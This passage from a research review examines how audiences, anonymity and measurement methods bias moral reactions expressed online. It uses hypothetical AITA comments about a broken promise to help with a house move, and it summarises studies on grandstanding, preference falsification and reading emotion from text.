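Having one observer more than doubled spending. Spending rose further in front of a group, but that increase could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment with 43 students and a different game had results in the same direction, but they were less clear.

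Three people rated the students' anger from their written explanations, and they rated students with an audience as slightly angrier. Those students may have felt angrier, or they may have written more angrily to justify what they had spent, and the ratings cannot separate the two. None of the students wrote that they had punished because someone was watching. But at least one student announced a false outcome when they had to announce their decisions aloud, so some of the concern for reputation was deliberate.

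Kurzban and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which people punished someone who had treated them unfairly. Those people punished about as much whether or not the experimenter could see what they did. If the contrast holds more widely, an audience affects the judgments of AITA commenters, who are third parties, more than it affects Tom's anger at Ruth.

An audience does not always make people harsher. Rom's *Impression Formation and Impression Management* describes experiments in which participants read how other people had answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground. Participants rated those who refused to cause harm as warmer but less competent than those who accepted it. They preferred the first group as paediatricians and the second as hospital managers.

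Rom and Conway (2018), in *The strategic moral self*, then asked whether people anticipate these impressions and act on them. In the first three of seven studies, participants correctly predicted how their answers would make them look. In the next three, they shifted their answers toward whichever trait the situation favoured, but only when the answers were public, so they probably had not changed their minds.

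On AITA, a commenter who writes "He could have hired movers" may look practical, while one who sympathizes with Tom may look kind. A researcher therefore needs to know what a forum's users admire before predicting which way an audience will bias commenters' verdicts.

### Moral grandstanding

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke define moral grandstanding as contributing to moral discussion in order to convince others that one is "morally respectable" (quoted in Osler, 2023, *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*). Grandstanding requires a motive, but signalling does not, so someone can signal loyalty by accident.

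Tosi and Warmke worked with psychologists to measure the motive. In *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019) compare grandstanding to lying, which depends on whether the speaker intends to deceive. Two people can write the same condemnation when only one wants to impress, so nobody can identify grandstanding from the meaning of the words alone.

The team therefore asked people about their motives, using ten statements that participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six measure the pursuit of prestige, such as "My moral/political beliefs should be inspiring to others". Four measure the pursuit of dominance, for instance by sharing beliefs to make people who disagree feel bad. The six samples were all American:

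| Sample | Participants | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 361 | None |
| Undergraduates | 356 | None |
| Adults matched to the census | 1,063 | None |
| Adults matched to the national population | 2,000 | None |
| Online workers | 499 | 296 after a month |
| Adults matched to the national population | 2,519 | 1,776 after a week |

Average prestige scores ran from 4.0 to 4.9 and average dominance scores from 2.3 to 2.6. People with higher scores reported more conflict over moral and political issues, such as fights on social media and lost friends. In the five samples that completed the full conflict questionnaire, conflict had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4 with prestige and 0.3 to 0.6 with dominance. Among the online workers, dominance scores also predicted conflict a month later, after adjusting for personality and earlier conflict. People on the left and right scored about the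 same, but those toward either extreme tended to score higher on prestige.

The results show that some people admit to using moral talk for status and that the tendency is fairly stable. They don't show how much online condemnation is grandstanding, because the researchers did not examine any posts. People may also be reluctant to admit that they want to shame others, or may not realize that they do. Some of the prestige statements, such as one about wanting to be on the right side of history, would also appeal to people with no interest in status.

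### The same questions in public and in private

Comparing people's public and private answers avoids having to ask about their motives. In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, Braghieri (2021) asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara to rate their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 10. Ten were on sensitive topics, such as reparations for slavery, trigger warnings and the removal of Confederate statues. An earlier survey had shown which answers students considered more acceptable on campus.

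Braghieri randomly assigned students to a private or a public group. The private group read that about 200 other students would see only the combined results, and that nobody would link answers to names. The public group read that those students would see individual answers, and that the laboratory's system already held participants' names. This suggested that names might be attached to the answers, although they were not.

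On the sensitive statements, the public group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end. Moderates and conservatives shifted more than liberals did, so the gap between liberals and everyone else was one and a half times as large in private as in public. A reader who took the public answers at face value would have underestimated how much students disagreed.

Students also wrote a short answer about whether it is acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. The public group more often defended disruption and less often discussed free speech. An audience can therefore change the arguments people write as well as the ratings they give.

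Private ratings can sometimes be recovered even when people shift them in public. Suppose readers rate how badly Ruth behaved from 0 to 10, and everyone adds two points in public. Anyone who knows this can subtract two points to recover each private rating. But if half the readers add four points and the other half add none, a public rating of 7 could come from a private 7 or a private 3. Subtracting the average of two points still gives the right group average, but it gives the wrong rating for every individual. In Braghieri's theoretical model, information is likewise lost when people differ in how much they care about their image.

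Braghieri measured the loss by calculating how much the answers revealed about students' other characteristics and behaviour, including how much of a $100 prize they would anonymously give to a women's organisation. The public answers contained 25 to 50 per cent less of this information. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure* that the version published in 2024 covered a second campus, in San Diego, and gave the loss as 30 to 50 per cent.

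Braghieri also paid other students to guess the results. They were fairly good at estimating the average shift but poor at identifying who had shifted. Most did not realise that political views were the main factor. Orlando reports that, in the published version, students tended to take public answers at face value when nobody had drawn their attention to social image. People hired to label comments may make the same mistake.

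Braghieri chose these political questions because students felt pressure over them, and people probably feel less pressure in a thread about a house move. Researchers therefore should not use the percentages to correct AITA verdicts, but they could use the study's design to do so, with Ruth's story in place of the 15 statements.

### Staying silent

People can keep a view to themselves instead of misstating it. Morales and Samahita distinguish silence from misstatement in their research on public opinion, and the distinction matters for anyone counting comments.

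Suppose Ruth's thread would normally contain 20 comments blaming her and 30 clearing her, but ten of the critics expect a hostile response. If those ten stay silent, the share of comments blaming Ruth falls from 40 to 25 per cent. If they write NTA instead, it falls to 20 per cent.

Silence distorts the count less than false verdicts do here, and it is easier to correct. A researcher who knows how often each side comments can weight the comments to account for silence. Weighting cannot fix the false verdicts, because ten of the critics are now counted on the wrong side, and correcting that requires knowing what commenters privately think.

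Recent evidence suggests that both strategies are common at American universities. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers Romm and Waldman held 1,452 confidential interviews with undergraduates at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan. The College Fix's *88 percent of students pretend to have progressive views* quotes their finding that 88 per cent had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did, to succeed socially or academically. Stewart-Williams's *In Case You Missed It…* reports that 78 per cent said they censored themselves on gender identity, 72 per cent on politics and 68 per cent on family values. More than 80 per cent had submitted classwork that misrepresented their views.

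The 88 per cent figure needs care because it counts a student who once pretended to agree at a party the same as one who pretends every day. The question also did not cover whether students ever pretend to be more conservative. Even in a confidential interview, the students had an audience in the interviewer.

Forum readers probably rely on silence more than these students do, because nobody notices when one of a thousand strangers closes a thread without commenting. A student has to hand in an essay, and friends may notice if someone says nothing during an argument. If forum readers do rely more on silence, differences in who comments are likely to distort AITA verdicts more than false verdicts do, although nobody has measured the two together on the forum.

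### From strategic to insincere

Even if condemning Ruth improves a commenter's reputation, it does not follow that the commenter condemns her for that reason. A commenter who does condemn her for that reason may still mean it.

A benefit can explain why people have a feeling without being their reason for expressing it. Hunger exists because it kept people's ancestors alive, but someone eating a sandwich usually isn't thinking about survival. Jordan and colleagues make the same point about punishment. People who punish need not be trying to look trustworthy, and may be acting out of moral outrage. That outrage could persist where it brings no benefit, including in anonymous settings. Kurzban and colleagues' students did not mention being watched, which fits this account, but they may simply not have wanted to admit that it mattered.

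The second step fails even when someone wants to impress. A commenter can think Ruth behaved badly and also hope readers will admire them for saying so. Grubbs and colleagues accept that grandstanders may sincerely hold the views they display. By contrast, the student who made the announcement in Kurzban and colleagues' experiment told the audience something untrue.

Some philosophers go further and defend public moral signalling. Neil Levy, whose argument Osler summarises, holds that part of the purpose of moral discussion is to tell others which norms one supports. People reasonably become more confident in a moral view when others share it, so it helps to know who does. Levy adds that there is little reason to think most signallers are lying, because moral anger is hard to fake and many people on social media post under their real names and have reputations to protect. Evan Westra argues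 that virtue signalling can also contribute to moral progress by showing people that a norm is changing.

These arguments support the practice more strongly than they support counting the resulting posts as evidence of people's moral reactions. Levy's point about confidence works best when people reach their views separately, which later commenters in a thread may not do. The point about real names does not apply to throwaway accounts. Signals could help change a norm, as Westra hopes, while making the new norm seem more widely accepted than it is.

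Osler's account of indignation shows how an expression can be sincere and still address an audience. Osler describes indignation as moral anger mixed with disbelief that such a thing could happen. People who feel ordinary anger often seek recognition from the offender, but indignant people often seek it from a wider community. By expressing indignation, people reveal what they value and expect of the world, which helps them find others who feel the same. Osler thinks this makes indignation useful online, where people may not know how to find others like themselves. The same feature makes indignation easy to use for showing off.

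Suppose a commenter writes, "I can't believe anyone would leave a friend to carry a wardrobe alone." Other readers learn from this that the commenter values loyalty and expects friends to turn up, but the commenter asks nothing of Ruth. The comment is still sincere if the commenter is shocked.

The written reaction may still be incomplete. The same reader might also have felt some sympathy for Ruth, who rarely gets to go to concerts, and left that out because it would have made the message less clear. An audience can therefore distort the record without anyone lying, by influencing which of their real feelings people express. A researcher who wants the whole reaction should ask what else the person felt.

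### Signs that a comment addresses an audience

Researchers have proposed several signs that someone is speaking to an audience, but have tested few of them on written text.

| Sign | Source | Has anyone validated it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change when other people can see them | Kurzban and colleagues, Rom and Conway, Braghieri | Yes, by experiment, but a single text cannot show it |
| Arguments move toward what the audience finds acceptable | Braghieri | Partly, for groups of students answering one question |
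| Written explanations sound angrier | Kurzban and colleagues | Partly, with small differences in one experiment |
| The writer reports wanting to inspire or shame others | Grubbs and colleagues | Yes, as a measure of stated motives, but not against posts |
| The writer praises their own moral record or says the world is watching | Grubbs and colleagues | No |
| Commenters outdo one another or call the answer obvious | Grubbs and colleagues | No |
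| The writer expresses indignant disbelief | Osler | No |

The last three are the easiest to search for in a large collection, but none is safe to use as a filter. Deleting every comment that begins "I can't believe" would remove sincere indignation along with any showing off.

A researcher could validate these signs by asking people to comment on Ruth's story. The researcher would tell a random half that their comment will appear on the forum under their usual username, and the other half that only the research team will read it. If 30 per cent of the public comments and 10 per cent of the private ones express disbelief, writing for an audience has made expressions of disbelief three times as common. The researcher could then ask everyone, in confidence, how much they blame Ruth and how angry they are, to find out whether the people who express disbelief are less sincere than the rest.

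## Allowing for anonymity

Most AITA commenters do not use their real names, so a friend who dislikes their comment cannot hold it against them. If people hide or misstate their views because they fear the consequences, anonymous writers should be franker than named ones. The evidence for this is mixed, partly because "anonymous" covers writers in very different positions.

### Names, pseudonyms and throwaway accounts

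Someone who posts under their real name may risk friendships or a job. A pseudonym protects these but can acquire a reputation of its own. Reddit gives each username a score, called karma, based on other users' votes. It also lets other people read what the username has posted, unless the user hides it. A regular AITA commenter may therefore have a reputation to protect among strangers who don't know their real name.

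A throwaway account is one that someone creates for a single post or conversation, so it has no established reputation to damage and usually won't be used again. Posters have more reason than commenters to use one, because their story may identify them. Ruth could hide her identity from almost every reader, but Tom would recognise the concert and the boxes.

### Whether anonymity frees people or makes them conform

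*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) makes the best-known argument that people are franker online. Disinhibition means that people online say and do things they would hold back in person. It can make them kinder and more open, or ruder and more threatening. Suler lists six causes. One is anonymity, which lets people separate what they write from the rest of their lives. The other five are that writers cannot see a reader frown, do not have to deal with an immediate reply, may hear the other person as a voice in their own head, may treat the online world as a game, and may forget about differences in status. Most of these causes would still operate if AITA required real names, so comparing named and unnamed comments tests only part of the theory.

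Suler also denies that disinhibition reveals a "true self". If a man contains his anger at work and vents it online, both behaviours are part of who he is, and so is whatever restrains him at work. A reader of Ruth's story might write "I'd be furious" anonymously but not say it to her face. They might hold back in person because they fear an argument, or because seeing her makes them feel sorry for her. In the second case, the anonymous comment leaves out part of their reaction. Suler's article is a clinical essay without measurements, so we can't tell from it how common either case is.

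Deindividuation is the loss of a sense of oneself as a separate individual, as in a crowd. The social identity model of deindividuation effects, which Russell Spears, Tom Postmes and other social psychologists developed, predicts that people who cannot tell one another apart pay more attention to what the group has in common, and follow its norms more closely if they identify with the group. Older theories held that deindividuation makes people ignore social norms.

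Postmes, Spears and colleagues tested this in 2001 with small groups who communicated by computer. They subtly prompted some groups to think about efficiency and others about caring for people. Anonymous groups followed the prompted norm, but groups whose members could identify one another did not. By this reasoning, an unnamed AITA regular is especially likely to judge Ruth as the forum usually judges people like her. The model doesn't predict the same for a visitor who followed a link from elsewhere, because they may not identify with the forum.

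### Acting as if someone is watching

Anonymity may also change little, because people keep behaving as if their reputation were at stake. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, argue that this habit is sensible because reputation usually matters and it takes effort to check each time.

The researchers tested the idea in a game with three roles. A Helper received 30 cents and could give half to a Recipient. A Condemner then rated how outraged they were at a Helper who had kept everything. Some participants played only the Condemner. Others also played the Helper, with different partners, so they had a chance to be generous. According to the costly-signalling model, condemning selfishness does less for the reputation of someone who has had a chance to help. But no other player could reward or punish Condemners for their ratings, and the researchers could not link the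 ratings to names, so a purely calculating person would have had no reason to let reputation affect their ratings.

Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, participants who could only condemn a selfish act reported average outrage of 35.2 out of 100, compared with 30.2 for the same act among those who could also help. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation. It remained when the researchers asked only about anger, and among participants who understood that nobody else could affect their pay.

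Hypocrisy is another possible explanation, since people who had just kept their own 30 cents may have felt awkward condemning someone else for doing the same. In the experiment for which Jordan and Rand report sharing rates, about a third of participants kept the money. If they alone caused a five-point gap, they must have lowered their ratings by about 15 points on average. A follow-up gave some evidence that the effect also occurred among people who tend to share.

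The evidence that habit causes the effect is weaker for outrage than for punishment. In four anonymous experiments where participants could pay to punish, those who deliberated less responded more to the chance to help, as one would expect of a habit. The outrage ratings showed no such pattern. Jordan and Rand also cannot tell whether participants felt more outrage or only reported more. If the habit is real, though, it affects private surveys as well as forums, because respondents may still answer as if they had an audience.

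An invented example helps to compare the three theories. Suppose 40 per cent of readers privately blame Ruth, while 25 per cent of named commenters blame her in a thread that favours her and 55 per cent do in a thread that has turned against her.

| Theory | Unnamed commenters who blame Ruth, friendly thread | Unnamed commenters who blame Ruth, hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Disinhibition, if fear was holding people back | More than 25%, closer to 40% | Less than 55%, closer to 40% |
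| Social identity model, if commenters identify with the forum | Less than 25% | More than 55% |
| Reputation habits | About 25% | About 55% |

If the two threads are the same size and the shifts are equal, the average across both is 40 per cent under every theory. A researcher who compares all named comments with all unnamed ones could therefore find no difference even if anonymity had a large effect. The comparison has to account for which way each thread leans. Goglia and colleagues found that AITA newcomers moved toward some official verdicts and away from others, which is another reason not to assume that one theory fits every thread.

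### Named and unnamed comments on petitions

Outside the laboratory, anonymous writers are not always more aggressive than named ones. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions from a German website. Signatories could publish their name or show readers only their postcode, and 29 per cent of commenters hid their names. They measured aggression using a list of 1,481 insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust, and found at least one in about a fifth of comments.

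Named commenters were slightly more aggressive than anonymous ones, even when the researchers compared comments on the same petition. The difference was only about 2 per cent, measured on one plus the number of aggressive expressions. It was concentrated in controversial petitions, subjects that the news media had called a scandal, and comments that used words such as "unfair". Commenters from smaller towns, where people are more likely to know their neighbours, were also slightly more aggressive.

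Rost and colleagues explain this by arguing that people who think they are defending a moral principle have no reason to hide their names, and that readers find signed criticism more credible. But commenters chose whether to show their names. If angrier people are more willing to sign, named comments will be angrier even if anonymity has no effect on what anyone writes. The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

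The website also offered only limited anonymity, because the organisers still asked for everyone's name and address. Commenters had signed the petition, so few risked voicing an opinion its other supporters would dislike. Only 4 per cent of petitions targeted an individual, whereas AITA commenters judge someone who may read every reply. The result is good evidence against assuming that people need anonymity to express outrage, but we can learn little from it about whether anonymity would help someone defend Ruth in a hostile thread.

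Studying a change in the law avoids the problem that people usually choose for themselves whether to be anonymous. Rost and colleagues cite research finding that after South Korea introduced a real-name law in 2007, aggressive comments fell among some groups of users but not others. The average effect of anonymity may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on any particular forum.

### Hostile people online and offline

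If anonymity made ordinary people hostile, they should be more hostile online than in person. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested this with surveys and experiments in the United States and Denmark. Americans rated online political discussions as more hostile than face-to-face ones (0.57 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1). But among 770 Americans who followed or joined political discussions, average self-reported hostility was 0.17 in both settings. The two scores had a correlation of 0.84, so people who reported being more hostile online also tended to report being more hostile in person.

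Bor and Petersen suggest that online discussion seems worse partly because people see more of other people's quarrels. Danish respondents reported seeing more attacks online than offline. The difference was 0.21 on the same kind of scale for attacks on strangers, 0.07 for attacks on friends and 0.04 for attacks on themselves. The American differences had the same order but were much smaller, at 0.06, 0.03 and 0.02. These results support visibility as part of the explanation, but they don't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

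People may forget or deny their own hostility, so Bor and Petersen asked participants in another study to reply to a Facebook post. Those who had described themselves as more hostile did write more hostile replies. Similarly, *The offline roots of online hostility* (Rasmussen, Bor and Petersen, 2024) linked Danish Twitter users' posts to administrative records and found that people with more hostile tweets had more criminal verdicts against them.

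These comparisons do not isolate the effect of anonymity, because online and offline discussions differ in many other ways. For example, anonymity could increase hostility while the size of the audience reduces it. Robertson and colleagues also reply that greater visibility itself makes the online environment more hostile. Some insults may come from people with a stable disposition to insult others everywhere, but a newcomer who sees a page of them may conclude that insults are expected on the forum.

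In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. People who were one standard deviation more hostile offline were, on average, 0.77 standard deviations more hostile online, and the link was strong in every country. People who would take large risks for money or status were also more hostile online. The survey shows that the consistency between online and offline hostility extends well beyond the United States and Denmark, but it relies on self-reports and cannot establish causes. Some people may have become hostile online first and then carried the habit offline.

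Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026), in *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, collected 9.25 million posts from 2019 to 2021 and linked them to survey answers. Users with more interest in politics and more online political activity wrote more hostile posts. Hostile users also posted more often and had more followers, so they are likely to be overrepresented in a collection of political posts.

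The measure of hostility in this study compares the words in a post with the words "political" and "hate", so it may give higher scores to people who simply discuss politics a lot. But political interest also predicted higher scores on a general measure of toxic language. A more serious limitation for studying anonymity is that participants had to share their usernames with the researchers, and those who most wanted to stay unidentified may have refused.

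Neither study measures moral reactions. "You let Tom down" is a moral judgment but isn't hostile, and an insult may contain no moral judgment. Still, the findings are a reason to check whether someone who insults Ruth also insults most other posters. If so, the insult is weak evidence about how people react to broken promises.

### What anonymity leaves in place and what it hides

Anonymity removes many of the personal consequences of an unpopular comment. A commenter can defend Ruth without losing Tom's friendship, or condemn her without having to face her at a party. But votes still determine how many people see the comment, and the forum's norms still indicate which comments other users welcome. Commenters also have a self-image to protect. Someone who likes to think of themselves as loyal may condemn Ruth even from an anonymous account, just as Smith's "man within" judges conduct that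 the public never sees.

The anonymity that gives people this freedom also means researchers know less about who is writing. They can compare a pseudonymous user's comments across threads, but a throwaway account has few comments to compare and rarely reveals its owner's age or gender. A study that includes only users whose background is known will therefore tend to exclude the people who took the most care to hide their identity, and who may have had the most to lose by being frank.

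Researchers may not even know how many people wrote the comments. Rost and colleagues note that readers of anonymous arguments have the same problem, since they cannot tell whether several came from one person. Suppose 24 comments blame Ruth, nine of them from different throwaway accounts, and 12 other comments clear her. If 36 different people wrote the comments, 67 per cent of them blame her. If one person wrote all nine throwaway comments, 16 of 28 people blame her, or 57 per cent. Counting each username once does not solve this, so a researcher should report the result with and without throwaway accounts.

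Users choose whether to comment from a throwaway or a pseudonymous account, so comparing the two kinds of comment in existing threads cannot isolate the effect of anonymity. Researchers could instead recruit regular AITA users and ask each for a private verdict on Ruth. They would then randomly assign each user to comment under their real name, their usual username or a new throwaway, on a copy of the thread that either favours or condemns her. The researchers would know who wrote every comment, but other participants would see only the account name.

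## Inferring a feeling from the words

Someone who reads "I'd be furious" under Ruth's story has to work out whether the commenter was actually furious. Ordinary readers guess, while annotators, whom researchers recruit to label text, choose from a list of defined emotions. Software counts emotion words or applies patterns learned from labelled examples. Researchers can check all these methods by asking the writers what they felt, although writers can misreport their feelings.

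### Asking authors how outraged they were

In three field studies for their 2023 study of overperception, Brady and colleagues used software to sort new public tweets about American politics by whether they expressed moral outrage. They then privately messaged the writers, 333 of whom reported how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think*, the writers answered within 15 minutes of posting, which left little time for their memory of the feeling to fade. Later, 650 other people read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage and happiness. These observers were politically partisan, and each judged 30 tweets, according to Dolan (2023) in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*.

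Observers generally inferred more outrage than the authors reported, but they estimated happiness more accurately. If observers had simply chosen high ratings on every scale, or authors had played down all their feelings, happiness would have shown a similar gap. Authors may still have underreported their outrage if they were embarrassed to admit to it but not to happiness.

Observers who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated outrage more. Brady suggested to Dolan that these people meet many highly outraged users and come to expect outrage from everyone. He added that authors exaggerating their outrage probably could not explain the whole gap, but that his team had not designed the study to separate the authors' effect from the observers'.

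Suppose a commenter's outrage at Ruth is 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. A careful reader would rate her comment 4, but a reader who expects outrage rates it 5. Half the error comes from her wording and half from the reader, but someone who compares only the 3 with the 5 cannot tell how much came from each. If annotators overestimate outrage and a developer trains a classifier on their labels, the classifier will learn to overestimate it too.

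Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a data-processing error had duplicated observations in the three field studies. Duplicates inflate the sample size, which can make a result seem more certain than it should. Carriere corrected the error and reproduced all the reported effects, so the duplicates did not produce the finding. However, a reanalysis of the same data cannot show whether other authors and observers would behave in the same way. The original team, Brady and colleagues, provided better evidence on that point by repeating their work in the second and third field studies, whose plans they had registered in advance.

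In two further experiments, participants read a simulated Twitter feed and judged the network as a whole. Some saw tweets for which observers had greatly overestimated the author's outrage, and others saw tweets with less overestimation. Those who saw the first kind of feed thought the network was more outraged, and Carriere's 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 2.09 to 2.51. They also thought that people in the network held more extreme views and disliked their political opponents more.

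The first feed also made outraged tweets seem more socially appropriate. Both groups still rated them less appropriate than neutral tweets, but the difference was smaller among those who saw the first feed. Northwestern University describes the two feeds as "more outraged" and "more neutral", so part of the effect on perceived group outrage may come from participants correctly noticing angrier wording.

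In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, Goldenberg and Willer use these results to distinguish three layers of amplification: people express more emotion than they feel, readers infer more emotion than the writers felt, and readers then overestimate the emotion of the group. The increase in outrage that likes produce belongs to the first layer.

A researcher studying a forum needs a different remedy for each layer. Drawing comments at random and scoring each one avoids the third, because nobody has to form an impression of the whole forum. The second remains, since a person or a program still has to score each comment. The first is already in the text, and only information about what the writers felt can reveal it.

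### Whether the outrage is felt at all

People who seem more outraged than they are can still feel some outrage. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Cheung and Inzlicht, 2024) offers evidence that real feeling accompanies Twitter use. The researchers sent 252 American users five short surveys a day for a week and received 6,218 replies. Each survey asked whether the person had used Twitter in the past 30 minutes and how strongly they had felt various emotions. The researchers measured outrage by adding the scores for "angry", "disgusted" and "repulsed".

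Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people reported 0.19 standard deviations more outrage when they had used Twitter than when they had not, after adjusting for their previous outrage and Twitter use (95 per cent interval 0.10 to 0.28). For comparison, talking to someone in person was associated with a rise of 0.15 standard deviations in well-being. The researchers infer that outrage on social media is not merely a performance, because only they would see the answers.

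That inference goes further than the data, because the researchers did not examine what participants wrote. Participants had scrolled through the feed in 74 per cent of the surveys that followed Twitter use, but had tweeted or retweeted in only about 18 per cent, so the finding mostly concerns people who were reading. The study would not detect a mismatch between feeling and writing, such as when a reader becomes furious but writes nothing, or when someone writes furiously but feels little.

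No single activity, such as tweeting, replying or scrolling, predicted outrage. Since people seldom tweeted, the study may have been too small to detect a link with writing. Using Twitter to look for information did predict a rise in outrage of 0.14 standard deviations, perhaps because people become outraged at the news they find. But people who are already angry may also go to Twitter to find out more. The three emotion scores do not show what people were angry about, so some of the measured outrage may not have been about a moral wrong.

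The study is strong evidence that at least some online outrage is felt. To learn how much of the outrage in comments is felt, a researcher has to link each feeling to a particular comment, as Brady and colleagues did with tweets. AITA commenters could answer the same questions about their feelings within minutes of commenting on Ruth.

### Reading one person's emotions

Counting emotion words is the easiest way to infer a feeling from text, but it works badly for individuals. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, combined four studies in which young adults in the United States and the Netherlands reported their feelings throughout the day for 6 to 14 days. These reports and the emotion words in the participants' Facebook posts did not predict each other.

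Human judges' ratings of how emotional the same posts were, however, consistently predicted how the writers felt, so the posts contained information about feeling that the word counts missed. Word counts might also be wrong about a sentence on AITA such as "I'd love to see her carry a wardrobe", which contains a positive word and no negative one, but which few readers would take for affection.

Human readers do much worse when they have to name the exact emotion. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled their own posts using a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Six annotators and five language models then labelled each post. Three of the annotators shared the poster's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

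Agreement between the authors and the outsiders ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table gives averages across emotions.

| Who labelled the posts | Share of the authors' emotions they found | Share of their labels that matched the authors' |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators similar to the author | 29% | 38% |
| Annotators different from the author | 24% | 36% |
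| Language models | 50% | 38% |

The models found more of the authors' emotions than human readers did, but were no more likely to be right when they named one. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race made little practical difference. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may read text better, but they still can't recover a feeling that left no trace in the words. One author wrote only "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and reported love, excitement and optimism.

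Some of the worst mismatches came from Reddit discussions, where annotators saw a post without the conversation around it. An AITA comment such as "Wow, what a friend" could refer to Ruth or to Tom, so annotators should see the story and any comment the writer is replying to. In other mismatched posts, writers chose "neutral" although their wording seemed emotional. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that emotional language does not always reflect an emotional state.

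The writers' labels for their own posts are also imperfect. Li and colleagues asked them to mark the emotions they thought a post expressed, which is not quite the same as asking what they had felt, and some of the posts were up to a year old. A few labels also looked careless. Part of the disagreement therefore comes from the writers' labels, not only from outsiders' mistakes.

The tasks differed, which probably explains why judges succeeded in one study and struggled in the other. Kross and colleagues needed judges to give only a general rating of positive and negative emotion, while Li and colleagues needed them to pick the right item from a list of 28. The second task is closer to what most sentimentalist standards require. To apply a theory that ties wrongness to resentment, we need to know whether readers resent Ruth, and we can't learn that from a rating that lumps resentment with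 sadness or boredom.

Outsiders also miss feelings. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compares customers' reports of their own emotions in service chats with outsiders' labels for the same messages. Of the messages whose writer reported annoyance or which an outsider labelled neutral, 11.7 per cent met both conditions. People contacting customer service may stay polite to get help, whereas people tweeting about politics may have reasons to sound angrier than they are. A researcher therefore cannot subtract the overestimate found in political tweets from comments about a house move, where outsiders could even underestimate the feeling.

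### Tracking the mood of a population

The same crude tools can be much more accurate for whole populations. For *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* (2021), Pellert, Metzler and colleagues worked with the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard*, which ran a one-question survey on its website for 20 days in November 2020. Readers gave 268,128 answers about whether they had a good or bad feeling about the previous day. The researchers compared each day's share of positive answers with the emotional tone of posts in the newspaper's forum, measured with a word list and a trained classifier.

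The two daily series correlated at 0.93. All readers, including those who never post, could answer the survey, so this is some evidence that the mood of a forum's writers can rise and fall with that of its silent readers.

When the researchers used Austrian tweets instead of forum posts, the correlation in their planned analysis was 0.63. It rose to 0.90 when they included accounts with more followers and compared the survey with tweets from a day later, perhaps because news takes longer to reach Twitter. They made those two changes after the planned analysis, so 0.63 is the safer figure.

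For studying outrage, the results for negative emotion matter more than the headline correlation. If text tracks mood well, good mood should have a strong positive correlation with positive emotion in the text and a strong negative correlation with negative emotion.

| What the researchers measured in the text | Correlation with good mood, forum | Correlation with good mood, Twitter a day later |
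|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Negative words | 0.03 | −0.74 |
| Positive tone, by classifier | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Negative tone, by classifier | −0.57 | −0.39 |

Counting negative words failed to measure mood on the forum, although it worked on Twitter. Pellert and colleagues suspect that forum users complain and swear in Austrian dialect, which the word list did not cover. A word list could fail in the same way on AITA if it omits terms like "YTA", or if it counts every "asshole" as an insult, even in comments that clear someone of blame.

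In *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large* (2021), Garcia, Pellert and colleagues compared 1.5 billion tweets posted in Britain over two years with a weekly YouGov survey of about 2,000 people chosen to represent the population. They first analysed the period up to October 2020 and registered a prediction that the same relationships would hold afterwards. Counts of sadness-related words correlated with the survey at 0.69 in the first period and 0.67 in the second. For fear, the correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.47. Counts of positive words barely tracked happiness in either period, but a trained classifier's estimates correlated with it at 0.58 and 0.55.

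The tweets in this sample tracked a national survey surprisingly well, given that most of them came from men. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people often tweet about the emotions of those around them. Tweets with sadness words were 75 per cent more likely than others to refer to a third person. If this is right, the text can be a good measure of a country's mood even if it poorly reflects its writers' feelings. In the AITA comment "Tom must have been gutted", the commenter likewise attributes an emotion to someone else. The comment would be useful to a researcher following Hume or Smith, who wants to know whether readers imagined Tom's position, but it would mislead one who counted it as the commenter's own sadness.

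Both studies measured everyday mood rather than reactions to a particular act. A pandemic or a terrorist attack changes many people's moods at once, which produces a large shared signal that can be detected in their writing. No similar event makes everyone who reads about Ruth angrier on one day than on another.

### What averaging removes and what it keeps

Text can fail for individuals and succeed for populations because averaging cancels random errors. If software reads one comment as too angry and another as too calm, the mistakes offset each other. An error that affects every comment in the same direction survives:

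average reading = average feeling + shared bias + average of the random errors

Suppose every critic of Ruth has an anger level of 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. The software overestimates the anger in every comment by two points, and it also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 4. The typical random error in the average score is 4 divided by the square root of the number of comments.

| Comments averaged | Typical random error | Likely average reading | True anger |
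|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 9 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 4.6 to 5.4 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 4.96 to 5.04 | 3 |

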